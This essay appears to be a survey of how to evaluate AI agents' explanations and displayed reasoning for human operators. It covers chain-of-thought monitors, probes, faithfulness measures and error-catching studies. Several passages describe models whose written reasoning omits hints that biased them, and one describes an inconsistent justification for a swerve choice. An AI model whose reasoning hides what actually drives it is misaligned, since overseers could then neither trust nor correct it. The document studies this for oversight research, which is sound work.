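*Monitorability Is Trainable* comes close to reading an intended action. On three benchmarks, it used probes on a model's activations and monitors that read its chain of thought to predict safety-related behaviour. Its training method made both kinds of prediction more accurate. A prediction counts as correct if the model then behaves as predicted, which is a reasonable standard for an alarm. But a correct prediction doesn't establish that the model uses the information behind it. The Sokoban researchers checked for such use by changing the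 activations.

Zaman and Srivastava read activations to find out whether a hint influenced a model when its written reasoning didn't mention it. They used a technique called the logit lens to trace hint-related concepts that never appeared in the written reasoning. A language model's last step converts its activations into a score for each possible next word. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of the model's next-word prediction partway through its computation.

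To check whether the hint's influence really ran through the reasoning, they used causal mediation analysis. In outline, this method compares the model's answers when only the reasoning changes:

effect through the text = P(*L* | *x*, *c*<sub>h</sub>) − P(*L* | *x*, *c*)

Here *L* is the hinted answer, *x* is the question without the hint, *c* is the reasoning the model wrote for it, and *c*<sub>h</sub> is the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 10 per cent of the time with its original reasoning and 45 per cent of the time with the reasoning it wrote under the hint. The text then accounts for 35 percentage points of the hint's influence, even if it never mentions the hint. For example, the model might have written at length about the evidence for the hinted answer and left out the evidence against it.

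Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints acted partly through the text in this way. A reader who followed such reasoning could therefore predict the answer correctly without learning what had biased the reasoning. The comparison tests the text as a whole, so it is weaker evidence for any particular concept that the logit lens picks out. The models were also answering quiz questions, and a word that a network favours mid-sentence is very different from a command it will run ten minutes later.

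### Explanations and people's ability to catch errors

Even faithful reasoning helps an operator only if it leads to better decisions. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that displayed reasoning can make a system appear to think and understand, which encourages people to defer to it. The paper concludes that nobody should treat such text as an explanation until researchers have shown that it is faithful, is useful, and helps people reject wrong outputs.

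*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people reject wrong answers. In the first study, 27 students solved puzzles by working out the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. The explanation was either a few lines of text from a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI system's answer.

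The students were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.67 per cent of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

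Two further studies gave separate groups of 20 people different kinds of help. One used visual puzzles and the other used written logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's answer was wrong on four questions out of ten:

| Task and what people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
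|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% (calculated) |
| Visual puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions: nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions: language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

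On the visual puzzles, people with written explanations corrected about 0.6 of the four errors they each faced, compared with 1.5 for people with probabilities. The difference between the kinds of help was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised puzzle-solving network, and the two systems made different mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of help. People may also have noticed more errors than they corrected, since a correction counted only if they found the right answer to a hard puzzle.

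Explanations clearly helped on the logic questions. A person who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 60 per cent, and only the group given the language model's explanations did better. Cohen and colleagues report that this group was significantly more accurate than each of the others. The evidence that explanations helped people correct the AI's errors is less certain, because the paper gives the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. Even this group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

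Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit logic questions because both are in words. A reader can compare each step of the argument with the question, but has to turn a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues caution that the studies also differed in their models and in the quality of their explanations.

None of the three studies measured whether the explanations were faithful. This may not matter much on a logic question, because a reader can find the flaw in an argument whether or not the model used that argument to reach its answer. But checking the argument doesn't show an operator what the agent will do in the future.

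## What the tests measure and where they disagree

Cohen and colleagues judged explanations by whether people reached the right answer, while METR judged written reasoning by whether it revealed the clue a model had used. An explanation could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. Each of the other measures in the eight cases also covers only part of the path from an agent's computation to an operator's decision.

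The table compares the tests by three links: from the agent's computation to the display, from the display to the agent's later actions, and from the display to the operator's understanding. "Display" here includes explanations, announced plans and decoded states.

| Measure | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of trust and understanding | Display to operator, but only as the operator sees it | Whether the operator is right; both other links |
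| Questions about the situation | Display to operator | Computation to display; usually also display to later actions |
| Prediction of the next action | Display to operator and display to later actions, combined | Computation to display |
| Team score | The combined effect of all three links | Which link failed, or whether the display mattered at all |
| Correct acceptance and rejection | Display to operator, through a decision | Computation to display; display to later actions |
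| Match between explanation and policy | Display to later actions | Display to operator; whether matching actions have the same cause |
| Effect of intervening on internals | Computation to display | Display to operator; whether the agent will keep to its plan |
| Plan adherence | Display to later actions | Display to operator; why the agent chose the plan |

Many of the mixed results in earlier sections come from comparing different rows. The RoboLeader group that performed best trusted the agent least. Reward bars improved people's descriptions of an agent but not their predictions overall. In Minecraft, the full decision tree improved predictions without speeding up building. In Sokoban, one probe predicted the agent's next box fairly well, yet changing the activations the probe read hardly affected the agent.

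### Average accuracy and dangerous actions

Even a measure that suits its purpose can mislead if it averages over easy and important cases. Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a junction 100 times. On 90 occasions it waits for the worker, and on the other 10 it drives into the worker's aisle, so the worker needs to pause it. Display A always shows "waiting". Display B shows "driving in" on 9 of the 10 dangerous occasions, but also on 15 of the harmless ones. If the worker believes whatever the display shows, the results are:

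| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on harmless occasions | 90 of 90 | 75 of 90 |
| Correct predictions on dangerous occasions | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Accuracy over all 100 occasions | 90% | 84% |
| Average of the accuracies on harmless and dangerous occasions | 50% | 87% |
| Needless pauses | 0 | 15 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 10 | 1 |

The worker with display A predicts the robot correctly 90 per cent of the time and misses every dangerous action. A worker with no display who assumed that the robot always waits would do exactly as well. Display B has lower overall accuracy, but it is the better choice if a missed danger is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless pause (15 extra pauses divided by 9 dangers caught).

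A short test might miss the problem. If researchers picked 20 of the 100 occasions at random, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that none was dangerous. The IMPACT experimenters avoided this by including bad plans in every block and scoring them separately.

### Ratings and objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers rely too much on asking people what they think of an explanation. These ratings may change with how a question is worded or who answers it. An explanation should also be actionable, meaning it can change what people do. To test this, they recommend objective measures such as whether people can predict an agent's next action, identify its goal, or say what would have to change for it to act differently.

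They acknowledge that objective measures have weaknesses too. People may be able to guess the next action, and a team may score well without using the explanation, so they recommend including a group that receives no explanation. They would also keep the ratings, partly because people's opinions may affect whether they adopt a system.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, put one of these proposals into practice. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to pick the right goal from the four. Guessing would give 25 per cent:

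| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence about as well as the video, but with the sentence they did little better than guessing. Even their very confident answers were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the video, where very confident answers were right 60.3 per cent of the time.

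The ranking also depends on the question. If the test asked people to predict the next action, the sentence would easily rank first because it states the answer. The saliency maps came from the method in *Explain Your Move*, and a map that helps someone solve a chess puzzle may not help them work out a Pac-Man agent's goal.

In the study by Towers and colleagues, people answered only four questions about each kind of explanation, and some found the descriptions confusing. The researchers also regret not including attention checks. People did better than guessing with the reward charts mainly because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could identify it by the minus sign.

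### Simplified tasks and real ones

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation has people do the real task, or part of it, preferably people who know the job.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features a model uses.

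Their main rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who claim that a display helps drone operators should test it on drone operation or a similar task. A formal measure that stands in for human testing is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it tracks something useful. By this standard, an engineer can't call a decision tree understandable just because it is small. The Ms. Pac-Man tree illustrates this, because its features are unlabelled.

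Faithfulness has no clear place in this scheme. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, describes functionally grounded evaluation as checking how well an explanation reflects the model. But Doshi-Velez and Kim's own examples concern properties such as sparsity, and a tree with ten rules is sparse even if it doesn't match the network it is meant to explain.

The scheme also does not show whether results from a simplified task carry over to the real one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of food. A simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and was wrong in 6 of 24 cases. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

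In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the system's answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time whether the explanation used photographs or ingredient lists, and 62 per cent of them said they would rather work with the system that showed photographs. In the decision task, other people judged the fat content themselves, with the system's advice. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists. But when the advice was wrong, people gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time with the photographs and only 48 per cent with the lists.

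The prediction task did not reveal an important difference between the explanations, and people preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. Thinking aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people described their thoughts while doing the decision task, 8 preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task.

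People answered correctly 46 per cent of the time on their own, 68 per cent with advice, and 74 per cent with advice and explanations. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting every piece of advice.

Prediction can still be a good measure for some operators. A worker who has to keep out of a robot's way needs to predict what it will do, whereas for someone judging the fat in a meal, predicting the AI system is only a stand-in for the real task. The objection about attention still applies to the worker, because someone carrying boxes may not study the screen as closely as a participant who has to answer a question about it.

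### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

An explanation that helps people make good decisions isn't necessarily faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and reject the others, so their decisions would improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model.

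Some explanations can make decisions, such as a decision tree trained to imitate a neural network. Researchers can measure the fidelity of such an explanation, which is how often its output matches the model's. Low fidelity shows that the explanation is unfaithful, but high fidelity supports faithfulness only if two models that make the same decisions must also reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in the literature but do not endorse it.

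They expect that critics can always find some input on which an explanation fails, because every explanation is an approximation. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for different tasks and kinds of input. Operators particularly need the breakdown by input. Display A, for example, is reliable when the robot waits and useless when it doesn't, and one overall score would hide this.

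Jacovi and Goldberg left the formula to others. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose one based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

In one study, researchers asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, then changed one or two details in each question. Five other language models predicted how the first model would answer the changed question, with and without its explanation of its original answer. Explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the prediction errors, depending on the model. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent removes 6 of the 20 points of error, or 30 per cent.

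However, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. It broke that principle when the men and women were swapped, swerving into the men.

Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. The warehouse example shows how wrong an average can be. Without a display, a worker who assumes that the robot always waits is 90 per cent accurate. Display A therefore has a gain of 0, and display B has a gain of (0.84 − 0.90) / 0.10, or −0.6. Display B catches nine dangers out of ten, but under the formula it would count as actively misleading. Mayne and colleagues reduced this problem in their tests by including a mix of outcomes, but an engineer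 who applied the formula to ordinary shifts would run into it.

Language models may also be poor substitutes for human predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain of about 0.05 by Mayne and colleagues' formula. The accuracy of language models doing a similar task rose by an average of about 15 points or more. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, and random guesses would match half the time.

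People's accuracy also depended on the follow-up question. It rose by 6 points when the question added relevant facts and fell by 2 points on one set of questions that a language model had written. Hong and Roth conclude that researchers should treat the choice of test questions as part of the evaluation.

Testing a method with questions about a known quirk can also make the method look better than it is. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They asked a stronger language model to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions, although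 the same kinds of tool had helped researchers find quirks that others had deliberately trained into models.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a trained-in quirk shows up in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural mistake is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools often detected both the cause and the mistake, but rarely the connection between them.

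The newer studies also disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped slightly more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. The tasks differed, so both results could be right. The disagreement matters to an operator deciding whether to ask the agent what it will do or consult a separate predictor.

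### A study of faithfulness and prediction together

None of these evaluations checks an explanation against the agent's computation and also tests whether people using it stop dangerous actions. A warehouse simulation could do both. The robot would follow a simple rule, taking aisle 2 when its battery is low and aisle 1 otherwise, and three groups of people would work alongside it:

- The control group would see the robot, its battery gauge and the aisles, but no display of its plans.
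- The true-reason group would also see the robot's intended aisle and the real reason, such as "aisle 2, because the battery is low".
- The false-reason group would see the same aisle with a plausible but false reason, such as "aisle 2, because aisle 1 is blocked".

The study would have four stages:

1. Before anyone takes part, the researchers change the battery level and the obstructions separately and record which change affects the route. This confirms that one display is faithful and the other isn't. With a neural network, they would intervene on its activations as well.
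2. Participants watch 20 trips on which the battery is low exactly when aisle 1 is blocked, so both reasons fit everything they see.
3. Participants carry loads through the aisles for 40 trips and can pause the robot. On 10 trips, at positions that vary from person to person, the robot is about to enter their aisle. The display is correct on five of these. On the other five, it has an outdated battery reading and shows the wrong aisle.
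4. The display disappears, and participants predict the robot's route in 20 new situations, including a low battery with aisle 1 clear.

The planted faults in the third stage would show whether a faithful reason helps people catch a mistake. Suppose the battery is low, aisle 1 is clear and the display wrongly shows aisle 1. The true-reason group would read "because the battery is charged" and could see from the gauge that it is not. The false-reason group would read "because aisle 1 is clear", look down the aisle and find nothing wrong.

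The researchers would count dangerous actions stopped and needless pauses separately. They would ask for predictions only in the fourth stage, so that the questions didn't make people study the display more closely while they worked. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) instead tests the same predictor first without an explanation and then with one. That needs fewer people, but human participants might improve just from a second look.

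If people stopped as many dangers with one display as with the other, it would matter little for this job whether the reasons were faithful. If the group shown the true reasons predicted better in the fourth stage but stopped no more dangers in the third, they had probably learned how the robot worked but couldn't use that knowledge while busy.

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the number of dangerous actions people stop, out of 10, has a standard deviation of about two, and the researchers want to detect a difference of one between groups. With three comparisons between groups and the usual limit on false positives, they need about 86 people per group, or 258 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Buçinca and colleagues excluded about 9 per cent of their participants, so the researchers should recruit around 285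 to allow for similar exclusions.

Karvonen and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on planted faults alone. The researchers could also run a learned agent through thousands of simulated shifts, collect the dangerous mistakes it makes on its own, and use some of them in a second version of the study. To support a claim about real warehouses, they would then have to repeat the study with warehouse staff, over enough shifts for the staff to get used to the display.
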